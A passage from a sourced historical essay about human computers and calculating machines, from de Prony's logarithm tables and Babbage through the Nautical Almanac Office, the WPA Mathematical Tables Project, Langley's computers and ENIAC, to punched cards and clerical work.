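| 5 | 25 | 9 | 2 |
| 6 | 36 | 11 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between a square and the one before it, and each second difference, the gap between neighbouring first differences, is always 2. A worker who has reached 25 adds 2 to the previous first difference, 9, to get 11, and then adds 11 to 25 to get 36. For the next square, the worker adds 2 to 11 to get 13, and then 13 to 36 to get 49. The worker doesn't have to multiply or know that the numbers are squares. The method works because (*n* + 1)² − *n*² equals 2*n* + 1, which grows by 2 whenever *n* grows by 1. The third differences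 are constant for cubes, the fourth differences for fourth powers, and so on.

Logarithms have no constant difference of any order, but over a short stretch their second differences are almost constant. The logarithms of 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002, to nine decimal places, are 3, 3.000434077 and 3.000867722. The two first differences are 0.000434077 and 0.000433645, so the second difference is −0.000000432. If the second difference stayed the same, the logarithm of 1,003 would be 3.001300935. The correct value is 3.001300933, and the error would grow with every further line of the table.

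De Prony's mathematicians reduced the error by using more columns of differences, and the second group kept it from building up by supplying fresh starting values. According to de Prony, the second group calculated one line in every hundred, and the workers filled in the other 99. With five columns of differences, each new logarithm took five additions or subtractions, so 1,000 of these operations a day produced about 200 logarithms. Louis Saget, one of the calculators, gave the same figure when he asked for a raise in 1795.

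### Errors in the tables

The office's payroll contradicts de Prony's famous description of his workforce. Jean-Louis Peaucelle, a retired professor of management, went through the administrative archives for *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012). He found that eight mathematicians and fifteen calculators did the first full calculation, which they finished in March 1795. That was about two calculators for each mathematician, far fewer than de Prony's figures imply. De Prony's numbers also grew over time, and in 1832 he wrote of 150 to 200 people.

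De Prony also said that his staff had done every calculation twice. According to Peaucelle, they began the second calculation only after errors were found. In 1795 another table-maker, Callet, published a pocket-sized table that soon became known for its accuracy. De Prony's office had prepared a rival table of the same size, and its surviving manuscript has many corrections, often in the third or fourth decimal place. From November 1795 to early 1798, 45 of the office's 75 employees recalculated and checked the large tables. The checking occupied about twice as many people as the first calculation and took roughly three times as long.

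By then de Prony had lost his supporters in government, and the large tables were never published in full. He blamed the collapse of the paper currency, which did hurt the printer. Peaucelle argues instead that de Prony had made no plan for catching errors. This explanation is more convincing, because the government was still paying for the work when the errors appeared.

De Prony also claimed that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the workers with the most limited intelligence. He gave no figures, and the long period of correction suggests that the adding was less reliable than he remembered. Many of the errors were simple failures to carry a digit. The claim was still very influential, because the English mathematician Charles Babbage used it to argue for a machine.

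### Babbage's inference

Babbage first argued in 1822 that a machcould replace de Prony's third group, the workers who did the additions, and he developed the argument ten years later in *On the economy of machinery and manufactures*. De Prony had shown that a very advanced calculation could be broken down until almost all the remaining work was addition. People who did not understand the calculation could do the additions, apparently better than people who understood it. Babbage concluded that this part of the work needed no understanding, so a machine could do it.

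Babbage illustrated this with three linked clocks that produce the square numbers. In effect, one holds the second difference, one the first difference and one the square, and each moves the next forward by the number it holds. His Difference Engine was meant to do the same with toothed wheels, for many more digits and columns.

Babbage also made an economic argument that dividing up mental work lets an employer buy exactly the skill each step requires. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, quotes his comparison with needle-making, where it would be wasteful to have a man who earns eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles turn a wheel when someone else would do it for sixpence. He thought it just as wasteful to pay an accomplished mathematician to add. Employers could act on this argument long before they had a good calculating machine, because it does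 not depend on one.

Calculating machines were slow to come into use. Babbage never completed his engine, and Roegel, who has reconstructed Babbage's 1827 logarithm tables, points out that he compiled them by hand. In 1853 Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son, built a working machine of the same kind, but nobody mass-produced it. The first calculating machine to sell in any numbers was the Arithmometer, which the French businessman Thomas de Colmar invented in 1820. Customers bought only 500 between 1821 and 1865, about eleven a year. It came into wide use in the 1870s, and by 1910 about 18,000 were in use around the world.

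Daston attributes the delay to machines that were hard to build, expensive and unreliable. Even in the 1870s, insurance companies, the main buyers, complained that the Arithmometer often broke down and took considerable dexterity to operate. Babbage was right that addition requires no understanding, but a machine still had to carry digits correctly across hundreds of wheels, day after day, and cost less than the wages of the people who already did the work.

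### Home computers before the machines

The British government had meanwhile reorganised human computers without any machinery. From 1767 the Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, produced the *Nautical Almanac*, a yearly book of predicted positions of the Sun, Moon and planets, which sailors used to work out where they were at sea. He sent instructions and printed forms to people around the country, who did the calculations at home for piece rates. Two people calculated each month's figures separately and a third compared the results.

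One of them was William Dunkin, a former miner who worked from his house in Truro, Cornwall. In 1831 the government moved the work to an office in London, and Dunkin was the only one of the home computers to move with it. For the rest of his life he regretted losing his home and independence. The others lost their work four decades before reliable calculating machines were common, because their employer wanted everyone in one room.

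Dunkin discouraged his sons from following him, but Edwin, aged seventeen, became a computer at the Royal Observatory in Greenwich in 1838. On his first day he worked from eight in the morning until eight at night. He took turns observing the stars, learned astronomy, and eventually became president of the Royal Astronomical Society. Most of the boys who started with him did not stay long, but the job could lead to a scientific career.

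By the 1920s the *Almanac* had gone back to home working. Its Superintendent, Philip Cowell, had let outside workers, mostly retired staff, gradually replace the permanent employees. These outside workers used logarithms and needed little supervision. The Royal Astronomical Society's *Obituary Notices* (1953) praises Cowell's planning but adds that the system could have lasted only a few more years, because the office had no way to train new workers. Leslie Comrie, an astronomer from New Zealand, became Cowell's deputy in 1926 and succeeded him in August 1930. He wanted to replace the logarithms with machines.

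### What the machines cost

In May 1928 the office asked the Admiralty, which paid for the *Almanac*, for permission to lease a Hollerith punched-card machine to calculate the Moon's positions. Businesses already used such machines for accounts and statistics. Daston found the estimate in the archives and credits the plan to Comrie, though Cowell was still Superintendent.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
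| Six months' rental | £264 |
| Cards | £100 |
| Wages for four operators for six months, and two for six more | £234 |
| Extra electricity | £9 |
| **Total** | **£607** |
| The same work by the old method, per year | £500 |

The old method required 10,000 sums of figures taken from seven tables. To use the machine, operators would first have to punch twelve million figures onto 300,000 cards. The Superintendent admitted that the initial cost was heavy but promised that the work would be faster, more accurate and less mentally tiring.

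The cards were worth punching because the office could reuse them. Astronomers calculate the Moon's position by adding many small corrections, each of which rises and falls over its own period. The office punched the values of each correction onto a separate pack of cards. For each date, an operator took the next card from every pack, and a machine called a tabulator added their values and printed the total. A sorter then returned the cards to their packs. Because the periods differed, the same combination of cards never occurred twice, although a single card might be used 20 times.

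In a 1932 paper quoted in Columbia University's *L.J. Comrie*, Comrie reported that operators had punched 20 million holes in half a million cards, and that the office had calculated the main terms of the Moon's motion from 1935 to 2000. He estimated that the work would cost £6,000 or more by hand and under £1,500 by machine.

That is a saving of at least 75 per cent. The saving on the *Almanac* as a whole was much smaller, at least 20 per cent according to Daston. The Moon's motion suited the machines unusually well because calculating it involved so much repeated addition. Other parts of the book still needed people to look up values, prepare forms and read proofs, and somebody had to plan all of it. Comrie told the Admiralty that preparing work for the machines and their operators now took 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation. He was explaining why the *Almanac* was a year behind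 schedule, so he had reason to stress the amount of preparation.

Machines also reduced the work of checking, which had taken de Prony's office so much labour. If someone writes 26 instead of 25 in the list of squares, the second differences change from 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 to 2, 2, 3, 0, 3, which shows where the mistake is. The office checked its figures this way instead of calculating them twice, but doing so by hand was slow. From 1933, a National accounting machine designed for business printed the differences automatically, and an operator could check several hundred values an hour, according to *Handling Figures*, a 1936 article in The Post, a New Zealand newspaper. The machine could also build a table from its differences. A century after Babbage described de Prony's third group of workers, an office machine on general sale could do their work.

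### Who lost work and who gained it

In October 1930 Comrie told the Admiralty that he wanted to replace "the old-time highly-paid computers who knew nothing but logarithms" with ordinary junior staff using calculating machines. Many of the old computers worked at home. The machines were too expensive to leave the office, and Comrie thought that lower-paid workers needed closer supervision, so the work had to move into the office, as it had in 1831.

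The new staff were mostly young women. About half a dozen had passed a competitive examination in English, arithmetic, general knowledge and mathematics. All had to be single because the Civil Service did not hire married women. The wages in the 1928 estimate come to about £78 a year per operator. Donald Sadler, a Cambridge mathematics graduate who joined in 1930 and later ran the office, started at £6 a week, about four times as much. Daston notes that Comrie saw no reason to keep women out of the higher grade of assistant, but he wanted to reserve the top two posts for men.

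It is harder to say how badly the home computers suffered, because no one seems to have traced them individually. They included retired staff and their relatives, as well as clergymen and teachers adding to a modest income. Losing the work would have hurt these people less than losing a full-time job, and some were probably near the end of their working lives. The permanent staff were safer. In 1937 the head of the office judged two brothers named Daniels too set in their habits to adapt to machines, but they kept their posts because nobody else was trusted to read the proofs.

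Home working also continued after the machines arrived. In *A Personal History of H.M. Nautical Almanac Office*, Sadler recalls that one large punched-card job in the 1930s needed between a quarter and half a million trigonometric values. Outside workers supplied most of them for piece rates, using printed tables and mental arithmetic. For some routine work, the office paid a penny per hundred figures. At that rate, a person had to produce 36,000 figures to earn the weekly wage given for an operator in the 1928 estimate.

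The women's work was narrower than the work it replaced. Comrie divided long calculations into numbered lines on printed forms, with instructions such as multiplying line 7 by line 10. A supervisor gave a packet of about 61 sheets, covering a whole year, to whichever woman was free, who usually filled in one line on every sheet before passing the packet on. Sadler thought this bored anyone of reasonable ability. Looking back, he believed most of the women could have learned to do a whole interpolation (working out the values between two known ones) and write down only the answer. If so, the work demanded little skill partly because Comrie had designed it that way.

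The Post said that many of the young operators could not define a cosine, and that anyone could learn to use an ordinary calculating machine in an hour. But two women who converted planetary positions with such machines each needed three months of private lessons from the Superintendent. Punched-card work also took skill. The women had to borrow time on machines in other offices, where one fed the tabulator while another assembled the next groups of cards by hand, fast enough to keep up. When worn cards jammed and tore, the women remade them, sometimes from scraps picked out of the machine. Sadler helped the expert operator, a Mrs Frayne, for one morning and was exhausted afterwards.

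### More people, or different people?

Daston argues that machines did not get rid of human calculators and may have increased their number, at least at first. The 1928 estimate gives her limited support because it includes operators' wages in the cost of a job. Comrie's request for larger rooms in 1930 also shows his office was filling up. In a 1948 interview, *From Pukekohe to the Nautical Almanac*, he remembered a staff of 12.

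But the office could have filled up without more people doing the work. Some of the new staff replaced people who had worked at home, and no one knows how many outside workers Cowell had used or for how many hours. The fall in cost doesn't show whether the number of workers rose either. If the old computers earned twice as much as the new staff and wages were the only cost, a bill 20 per cent lower would still pay for 60 per cent more people. Daston's claim is therefore plausible for the *Almanac* but unproven.

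Cheaper calculation also clearly led Comrie's office to do much more of it, and the increase alone would have required more staff. The office had predicted when the Moon would hide bright stars for observers in Britain and the Empire, and under Comrie it did so for most of the inhabited world. He and a German colleague, Jean Peters, also planned two huge trigonometric tables, for which the office's Burroughs adding machine produced nearly ten million values. The larger one came out in Germany in 1939, but nobody would pay to publish the other, which went unpublished like de Prony's tables.

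### The importance of the middle group

Babbage's argument concerned de Prony's lowest group, but Daston thinks historians should pay more attention to the seven or eight people in the middle group, who turned advanced mathematics into steps that someone else could carry out. According to Daston, managers did more and more of this work as machines spread. A French railway accountant of the 1920s summarized the approach as "First organize, then mechanize." Daston says this work eventually developed into computer programming.

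Her best example is the Moon's position as it crosses the meridian at Greenwich. Under the old system, Comrie wrote, he told one man to do the job and received copy for the printer four or five months later. Under the new system, six or seven people shared the work and needed 100 to 120 different sets of instructions. Supervisors had to choose methods that suited each machine, divide the calculation into steps, decide who or what should do each one, and train the operators. They had to replan much of the arithmetic because a method that was quick on paper might be slow on a machine.

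De Prony's case also supports Daston, though for a different reason. His workers could add, but nobody had organised a good way to find their mistakes, so the project fell years behind. In both offices, planning mattered at least as much as the mathematics.

The planners did not necessarily matter most. By Comrie's own estimate, 70 to 80 per cent of the calculation was not preparation, and this part depended on operators who could concentrate for hours, which Daston herself stresses was tiring. Psychologists who tested women on accounting machines in 1931 counted sixteen steps in each calculation and concluded that nobody could keep up the necessary attention for long without rest. Most of Daston's evidence about supervision also comes from letters in which a superintendent was asking for money, space or staff. Sadler, who saw the work more closely, gives the largest share of the credit for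 organising the routine calculations to W. A. Scott, who held the lowest permanent grade in the office.

### Who decided what to calculate

The French government founded de Prony's office in 1791 to help share out a new land tax. This required knowing what land in each part of the country earned, which no one knew how to work out. De Prony measured the areas of the departments instead, and then turned to making mathematical tables. The people who did the adding had no part in that decision. De Prony said that the government had ordered him to create the greatest monument of calculation ever conceived. Peaucelle quotes a letter of 1797 in which de Prony admitted that the tables had nothing to do with his duties as director, and argues that he had replaced a hard task with an easier one that interested him more. Both accounts may be partly true, since de Prony had powerful supporters who approved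 the staff he asked for.

Comrie was largely free to choose his methods. He redesigned the *Almanac* for 1931 almost single-handedly and decided how much error was acceptable, allowing the last digit of a planet's position to be wrong by one or possibly two. But the Admiralty controlled his budget and every permanent post, and he fought it constantly for more staff. He also took on calculations for others, including a War Office project on how wind affects the sound of enemy guns, and hired extra workers with his own money. These workers shared the office and its machines with the official staff.

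On 19 August 1936 a team from the Admiralty arrived without warning, suspended Comrie within a couple of hours and took away the papers on the wind project. He never worked there again. Almost all the people he had personally been paying also lost their jobs, because the Admiralty objected to whose calculations they were doing.

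## The end of the human computer, 1938–1970

In 1938, two years after the Admiralty suspended Comrie, a much larger computing office, the Mathematical Tables Project, opened in New York. It was part of the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which gave work to unemployed Americans during the Depression. The project grew to about 450 human computers. Other large groups worked for the army and for aircraft researchers. By about 1970 employers were dropping "computer" as a job title for a person. Historians know much less about where these people went afterwards than about the work they did.

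### The Mathematical Tables Project

Grier (2001) writes in *The Human Computer and the Birth of the Information Age* that the WPA required the project to use labour-intensive methods because it wanted to employ as many people as it could. The project's leaders kept its few second-hand adding machines for calculating starting values and checking results. Nearly everyone else used pencil and paper.

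Gertrude Blanch, the mathematical director, had a doctorate from Cornell but had been keeping the books for a hat shop. Most earlier computing groups employed educated assistants who could work independently, as Grier (1998) notes in *The Math Tables Project of the work projects administration*, though de Prony's office was an exception. Many of Blanch's computers knew little arithmetic. *Prehistory*, a short history by the American standards agency NIST, reports that she had most of them only add, while fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and just one or two did division.

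Many of the computers did not understand negative numbers, so they wrote positive numbers in black pencil and negative ones in red. A sign on the wall told them that black plus black made black and red plus red made red. Anyone who had to add a black number to a red one handed the sheet to another group, Group 2.

Blanch also found that doing each sum two or three times did not catch enough mistakes. People who use the same method on the same problem tend to make the same errors, as Grier explains in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America. Like Comrie, Blanch had her staff check the finished tables by taking differences between neighbouring values and looking for jumps.

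The project published 28 volumes of tables, but many scientists looked down on it. One member of the National Academy of Sciences argued that poor people were by definition unsuccessful and so could not be scientists. He wanted to spend the money on fellowships, which he guessed would have supported up to 30 mathematics students instead of 450 workers and their families. Other scientists, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Philip Morse, brought the project their own problems to solve.

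The WPA ended its support in early 1943, and the project had to shrink. It survived on war work, then on money from the navy. In late 1947 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, decided to move the office out of New York. The following May, the bureau's advisers agreed to pay for computing in Washington but left the New York staff without secure funding, according to a bureau report. Only about 25 people moved.

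The Bureau was already planning to acquire three electronic computers, which may have made it less willing to pay for a large staff. But none was running yet, and the biggest cut had come five years earlier, when the relief money stopped. Machines were therefore not the reason most of the 450 lost these jobs. Nobody seems to have traced what happened to them, but many may have found better-paid work in 1943, when war industries were hiring.

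### The computers at Langley

The Langley laboratory in Virginia was the main research centre of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which became NASA in 1958. Its engineers did their own calculations until 1935, when Langley set up a pool of five women to do them. The pool had 75 members by 1942, and by 1946 the computing department had trained about 400 women, according to McLennan and Gainer's *When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (2012). The Langley pool was three years older than the New York project, although Grier's article for the Mathematical Association calls the project a forerunner of the Langley office.

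In a wind-tunnel test, columns of liquid rose and fell with the air pressure at different points on a model. Human computers read the heights from photographic film, used slide rules and desk calculators to turn them into pressures and forces, and plotted the results. According to a 1942 report, they did more in a morning than an engineer working alone could do in a day. Engineers complained that repetitive calculation wasted their education, and Babbage had used the same argument for dividing up mental work.

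The engineers kept their jobs after giving up this task because the laboratory had plenty of other work for them. The laboratory paid the women much less than the engineers. In the 1940s a junior computer held a "subprofessional" grade and earned $1,440 a year, while a junior engineer started at $2,600. Many former computers later said that Langley had hired men with similar qualifications as engineers. Computing still paid far better than most of the women's alternatives. One woman had been earning $550 a year as a teacher in North Carolina.

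During the war Langley began to hire Black women with degrees and put them in a separate section, the West Area Computers. They did the same work as the white computers, but Langley made them use separate toilets and sit at cafeteria tables marked "colored". Miriam Mann, who joined in 1943 with a chemistry degree, first had to take a further chemistry course, which Langley required of all Black computers. Another woman had accepted a job in the chemistry division, but Langley sent her to the West Computers because the division did not employ Black staff.

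### Calculating the path of a shell

Gunners needed tables showing how far a shell would travel at each angle of the gun, in different winds and temperatures. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about 200 women to calculate these tables during the Second World War. Some worked in Maryland and others at the University of Pennsylvania in Philadelphia. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) quotes one of them, Kathleen McNulty, on how they did the calculations.

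The computers calculated each shell's path in short steps, usually of a tenth of a second. Suppose a shell is moving at 2,800 feet per second and air resistance is slowing it by 200 feet per second every second. Ignoring gravity, after a tenth of a second it has slowed to 2,780 feet per second and moved about 279 feet. The resistance is different at the new speed, so the computer had to recalculate it before the next step. Near the speed of sound, where shells wobbled, the steps might need to be ten times shorter.

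McNulty remembered about fifteen multiplications and a square root in the equation. If each step needed that many, a one-minute flight would take 600 steps and 9,000 multiplications. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* says one trajectory took 30 to 40 hours by hand, which would mean a multiplication roughly every fourteen seconds. The university also had a differential analyser, a mechanical device that solved such equations much faster, but the army still could not get its tables quickly enough.

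### What ENIAC took over and what it created

The army paid engineers at the university to build ENIAC, an electronic machine that could do this arithmetic. In July 1945 the army assigned six of its best computers to learn to program the machine. They were McNulty, Frances Bilas, Betty Jean Jennings, Ruth Lichterman, Elizabeth Snyder and Marlyn Wescoff.

| Part of the work | Before ENIAC | With ENIAC |
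|---|---|---|
| Planning the steps | Computers followed a method from their training | Programmers fitted the method to the machine's circuits |
| Arithmetic | Computers used desk calculators or the analyser | ENIAC |
| Keeping intermediate results | Computers wrote them on paper | ENIAC, or punched cards when its memory was full |
| Setting up | Little for hand calculation | Programmers set switches and plugged in cables |
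| Finding mistakes | Computers checked their figures every four lines | Programmers also looked for dead vacuum tubes and bad connections |

No manual existed when the six women started. They were given the wiring diagrams and told to work out how the machine operated and then how to program it. Jennings recalled that they learned to trace a fault almost to the individual tube, at least as well as the engineers could.

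When the army showed ENIAC to the press in February 1946, the *New York Times* reported that the machine had solved a problem in 15 seconds that would have taken a trained man several weeks. Light points out that this comparison leaves out the time the women spent setting the machine up. That time mattered less when the machine then ran many similar problems, as it would for a firing table. Like setting type for a book, programming took a lot of work once, and each repetition then took very little.

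### Clerical grades and missing names

The army gave McNulty a subprofessional grade when it hired her as a computer, and employers still saw programming as clerical work, an extension of what human computers already did. Light attributes this more to who did the work than to its difficulty. Men designed the hardware and women prepared the problems, so the project's leaders treated the hardware as the real achievement. The women still needed to understand the mathematics and the circuits, and Light finds no sign that the machine reduced their skill.

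Light's argument is convincing for the six, although much of the evidence about their skill comes from their own recollections decades later. It is weaker for human computers in general, because the army chose these six from among the best of about 200.

Newspapers and the army also gave the women very little credit. War Department press releases named three men as mainly responsible for ENIAC. The *New York Times* wrote that the machine could do work that would take 100 trained men a year, though the laboratory had hired almost no men as computers. An army recruiting advertisement later used a photograph of ENIAC with the women cropped out. Light allows that the cropping had an innocent explanation, since the women were civilians and the army was recruiting soldiers.

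People involved disagreed about who had prepared the February demonstration. Herman Goldstine, the army officer on the project, wrote that he and his wife Adele had prepared it, and that the supervisor John Holberton "and his girls" had helped with the simpler problems. Light credits Snyder and Jennings with the program for the shell's trajectory, the kind of calculation ENIAC was built to do. Adele Goldstine, who wrote ENIAC's operating manual and trained many of the computers, also got little public credit.

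### What happened to the computers

Scientific American's *The Story of NASA's Real "Hidden Figures"* gives the popular account, in which the West Computers became engineers, programmers and Langley's first Black managers. Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?* similarly says that the machine took the title of computer and "the human operator became a programmer". Some people did have careers like this. Katherine Johnson went from the West Computers to calculating trajectories for the first American astronauts. Snyder, under her married name, Holberton, programmed the UNIVAC computer and worked on the programming languages COBOL and FORTRAN.

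Dorothy Vaughan ran the West Area unit from 1949 until 1958, when Langley merged it into a desegregated division. She never returned to management, but she became an expert in FORTRAN and helped other women learn to program. Christine Darden had already studied programming when Langley hired her as a computer in 1967. After five years without promotion, she moved to research on sonic booms, and she later earned a doctorate in engineering.

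McLennan and Gainer write that many Langley computers made long careers there. This is quite believable, because Langley let women stay after they married and had children, which was unusual at the time. But the evidence includes many interviews with former computers, and women who stayed for decades are easier to find than women who left in 1946. No one has published an account of what became of all 400.

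The most complete staff history covers a smaller NACA site, the flight-test unit at Muroc in the California desert. Sheryll Goecke Powers, who had worked there since 1963, compiled it for NASA in 1996 from photographs, telephone directories, reports and colleagues' memories. She identified 29 women who worked there as computers between 1946 and 1954, leaving out some who stayed only a few months. In the early years they worked closely with the engineers, and 11 of them co-authored research reports between 1948 and 1952.

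Their position got worse well before electronic computers arrived. After the war, many men had studied engineering at the government's expense, so the site no longer needed women to act as junior engineers. It moved the computers into a separate service group, hired new ones who mostly had no degree, and gave them more routine work. The site also assigned jobs by sex. When a man with a degree in meteorology applied for a computer's job in the early 1950s, the site made him an engineer instead. When Harriet DeVries, who had worked with the computers as a student, came back as a qualified engineer, one of the men wanted her to keep working as a computer.

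In the 1960s the site brought in digital computers and hired people with degrees to program them. Magnetic tape then replaced the film on which aircraft had recorded their measurements, so nobody had to read film by eye any more. The remaining human computers ended up running programs that others had written. Four of them were promoted. Mary Little became head of programming and data processing, and Roxanah Yancey, Katharine Armistead and Betty Scott Love took engineering posts. Powers reports that the others eventually quit, retired or moved to different jobs.

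Powers's history shows that, at one site, promotion was the exception among the women who were still there in the 1960s. Four out of 29 is not a success rate, however, because most of the women from the late 1940s had left by the early 1950s, often because they had married, had children or gone back to their old laboratories. The group that worked with the machines in the 1960s also included later recruits, whom Powers did not count.

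The end of the war had already eliminated far more of these jobs than machines had. The US Women's Bureau reported in 1948 that the government had dropped most of its wartime research projects after Japan surrendered. Light notes that the National Bureau of Standards still had openings for computers after the war but gave most of them to men returning from military service. In January 1946, before the public had seen ENIAC, the army's ordnance office in Washington sent the Ballistic Research Laboratory rules for deciding whom to lay off. At least four of the six women chosen for ENIAC continued working with it after it moved to Maryland in 1947, most of them only briefly.

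Grier also writes that most wartime computing groups had broken up long before 1952, when electronic computers were not yet common, and that the machines steadily replaced the few groups that were left. After the Bureau of Standards completed its first two machines, SEAC and SWAC, its human computers took other jobs, such as operating the machines or checking programs by recalculating the results. The women at Muroc found that operating a machine was not necessarily a better job.

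Smaller groups lasted much longer. According to Smithsonian magazine, teams of human computers were common until the 1980s because there were too few electronic computers to meet demand. In 1954 Morse organised a conference for people who still calculated by hand. Two veterans of the New York project edited the resulting *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, which sold over a million copies. At the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, the women learned to program while still doing other calculations. Around 1970 the laboratory changed their title from "computer" to "engineer" but required new recruits to have engineering degrees. This protected the women already there and made it harder for others like them to get in.

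### Computers and programmers

The New York project at its largest, the army's wartime computers and the women trained at Langley by 1946 add up to about 1,050 people. This is only part of the national total, since many other organisations employed computers and few kept records that historians can use. By 1970, programmers in the United States outnumbered these three groups many times over, which shows that demand for the mental work surrounding calculation had grown.

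We can infer almost nothing about what happened to those 1,050 people from the growth in programming jobs, because the total would have been much the same whether all or none of them became programmers. A programming job in 1960 would also have come too late to support someone who lost a computing job in 1943 or 1946.

Many programmers had not been human computers. Muroc hired graduates as programmers while it still employed human computers. The historian Thomas Haigh argues in *Chromium Plated Tabulator* that computer jobs in business grew out of earlier work with punched cards and office methods. Women who had calculated trajectories during the war had no particular claim to these jobs.

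Human computers therefore can't be followed from one census to the next, as Feigenbaum and Gross followed telephone operators. The occupation disappeared, some of its members did very well, and many left for reasons unrelated to machines. No one can say how many of the rest ended up with worse jobs, or none, because of electronic computers.

### Who chose the problems

At Langley, engineers decided what they wanted to know, designed the tests, and used the computers' results to plan the next ones. In New York, Blanch and her planning committee prepared the calculations, increasingly for outside scientists and the armed forces. Once the work became secret, she removed units, physical descriptions and anything else that might help her staff guess what they were calculating, and some of them did sums for the atomic bomb without knowing it.

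ENIAC's programmers understood more about how a problem was solved than they had before, but had no more say in choosing it. The army had paid for a machine to make firing tables. John von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, suggested using it first to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Two physicists arrived from Los Alamos in the summer of 1945, when McNulty and her colleagues had barely learned to program a trajectory. The women taught them how the machine worked, then set up the physicists' problem and ran it using a million punched cards. The war was over by the time the women returned to calculating the paths of shells.

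## Adding machines, punched cards and office clerks, 1890–1950

Most people who calculated or kept records for a living worked in ordinary offices. Between 1890 and 1930 their employers bought machines that counted, added and printed figures far faster than a clerk could. The number of American clerical workers rose almost tenfold over the same period.

### One census record

The United States census of 1890 was the first large job for punched cards. Herman Hollerith, a former census employee, had designed the system. Clerks read the census-takers' forms and made a card for each person, punching a hole in a different position for each answer, such as "married", "farmer" or "45".

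A second clerk laid the card in a reader and lowered a set of pins onto it. Any pin that met a hole went through and closed an electric circuit, which advanced a counter by one. The tabulator had 40 counters, so a single card could add one to the counts of men, farmers and married people. The circuit could also open one compartment of a sorting box, where the clerk dropped the card. Once the farmers' cards were together, the office could run them again to count those over 40. This machine had no printer, according to the online Early Office Museum, so somebody had to read the dials and write down the totals. The Nautical Almanac Office later leased a more advanced model that could add and print.

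Hollerith won the contract in an 1888 contest in which three competitors processed old census returns from St Louis. According to the Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine*, he took 72.5 hours to transfer the data from the forms, while the others took 100.5 and 144.5. HistoryNet gives the counting times as 5.5 hours for Hollerith and 44.5 and 55.5 for the others. His machine was thus at least eight times as fast at counting, but his system took only 28 per cent less time than the faster rival's to transfer the data. People still did all the punching, which took up 93 per cent of his total time.

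### What the census saved

WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) reports that the cost of processing the census fell by $5 million. The reference publisher Salem Press gives the same sum as an estimate of the labour saved, which would be a comparison with a hypothetical census done by hand rather than with another real census. Neither account shows how the figure was calculated.

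By a rough calculation, the machines would have had to run through the full set of cards about twenty times to save $5 million. An average operator handled about 7,000 cards a day, at least ten times as many as by hand, according to the Computer History Museum's *Making Sense of the Census*. At that rate, one run through cards for 62 million people took about 8,900 working days. If the work took ten times as long by hand, each run saved about 80,000 days, or a year's work for 270 clerks. Davies (1982), in *Woman's Place is at the Typewriter*, quotes a Treasury salary of $900 a year for female clerks in 1869. At that wage, each run saved about $240,000, before subtracting the rent on the machines. The census office did run cards more than once, and the saving may well have been large, but the $5 million probably includes tables that nobody would have paid clerks to make by hand.

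WETA notes that estimates of the time saved range from a month and a half to three years. The estimates differ partly because writers mean different things by finishing the census. Salem Press says that the head count took three months instead of more than two years, and that a complete analysis took another three years. HistoryNet says the whole census took 30 months. The growth in output is clearer, since by December 1891 the office had published ten times as much information as it had at the same stage a decade earlier.

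### One customer's account

A shop or gas company that sold on credit needed a running balance for every customer. A bookkeeper copied each purchase from a sales slip into a handwritten ledger, worked out the new balance, and later copied the month's entries onto a bill. A bookkeeping machine combined an adding machine with something like a typewriter.

Suppose a customer owed $40.00, bought goods for $15.50 and paid $30.00. The operator found the customer's ledger card, put it in the machine and keyed in the old balance, the purchase and the payment. The machine printed each amount in its column, then calculated and printed the new balance of $25.50. It could print the same figures on the customer's bill at the same time.

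The machine also added up everything the operator had entered, and she could compare this total with a separate total of the slips. If she had typed $51.50 instead of $15.50 for the purchase, the two totals would differ by $36.00. They would still agree if she had put the purchase on another customer's card, so the check could not catch that mistake.

*An Introduction to Mechanical Accounting Methods* (1955), a manual from the manufacturer Burroughs, covers designing ledger forms, preparing slips, posting entries and proving totals as separate topics. A bookkeeper with a pen had usually done most of these steps alone, but a large office could give them to different people.

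### More machines and more clerks

The Early Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers* gives the number of bookkeepers, cashiers, accountants, typists, stenographers and clerks, excluding shop clerks. The number of men is the total minus the number of women.

| Year | All clerical workers | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 381,000 | 73,000 | 308,000 | 19% |
| 1900 | 708,000 | 214,000 | 494,000 | 30% |
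| 1910 | 1,524,000 | 573,000 | 951,000 | 38% |
| 1920 | 2,838,000 | 1,396,000 | 1,442,000 | 49% |
| 1930 | 3,739,000 | 1,964,000 | 1,775,000 | 53% |

Clerical employment continued to grow after 1930. In *Keys to Upward Mobility*, Rashid (2025) counts over 1.1 million women working as typists, stenographers and secretaries in 1940. The number of bookkeepers rose up to 1950, according to Hartmann's (1987) summary in *Computer Chips and Paper Clips*.

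If machines had halved the labour in each entry, ten times as many clerks could have made twenty times as many entries. Some of this extra work existed because entries had become cheaper, which is the effect of elastic demand. The rest would have existed anyway, because companies were growing and merging and needed more letters and records. Davies attributes most of the growth to this second cause. Census totals can't separate the two, because both increased the number of clerks.

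There is some direct evidence that offices used machines to produce more figures. The Joint Consultative Council's *The Effect of Mechanisation on the Salaries, Status, and Promotion Prospects*, a British report from the mid-1930s, found that machines had reduced railway staff less than expected because the railways now wanted more statistics and costings. Cohn (1985), in *The Process of Occupational Sex-Typing*, noticed the same change in the archives of the Great Western Railway and the Post Office, where the Victorian records contain few statistics but those of the 1920s break down the whole organisation's work in fine detail.

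Machines also did only a small part of clerks' work. Byrne (1935) reports in *Women Who Work in Offices* that, of 5,020 American office workers who described their jobs in 1930–31, 3 per cent operated machines full-time and about 30 per cent used some machine other than a typewriter. A third of the women in this survey worked in offices with fewer than five people, where one person might be secretary, bookkeeper and cashier, so an adding machine saved her some time but could not replace her.

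### What the Women's Bureau found

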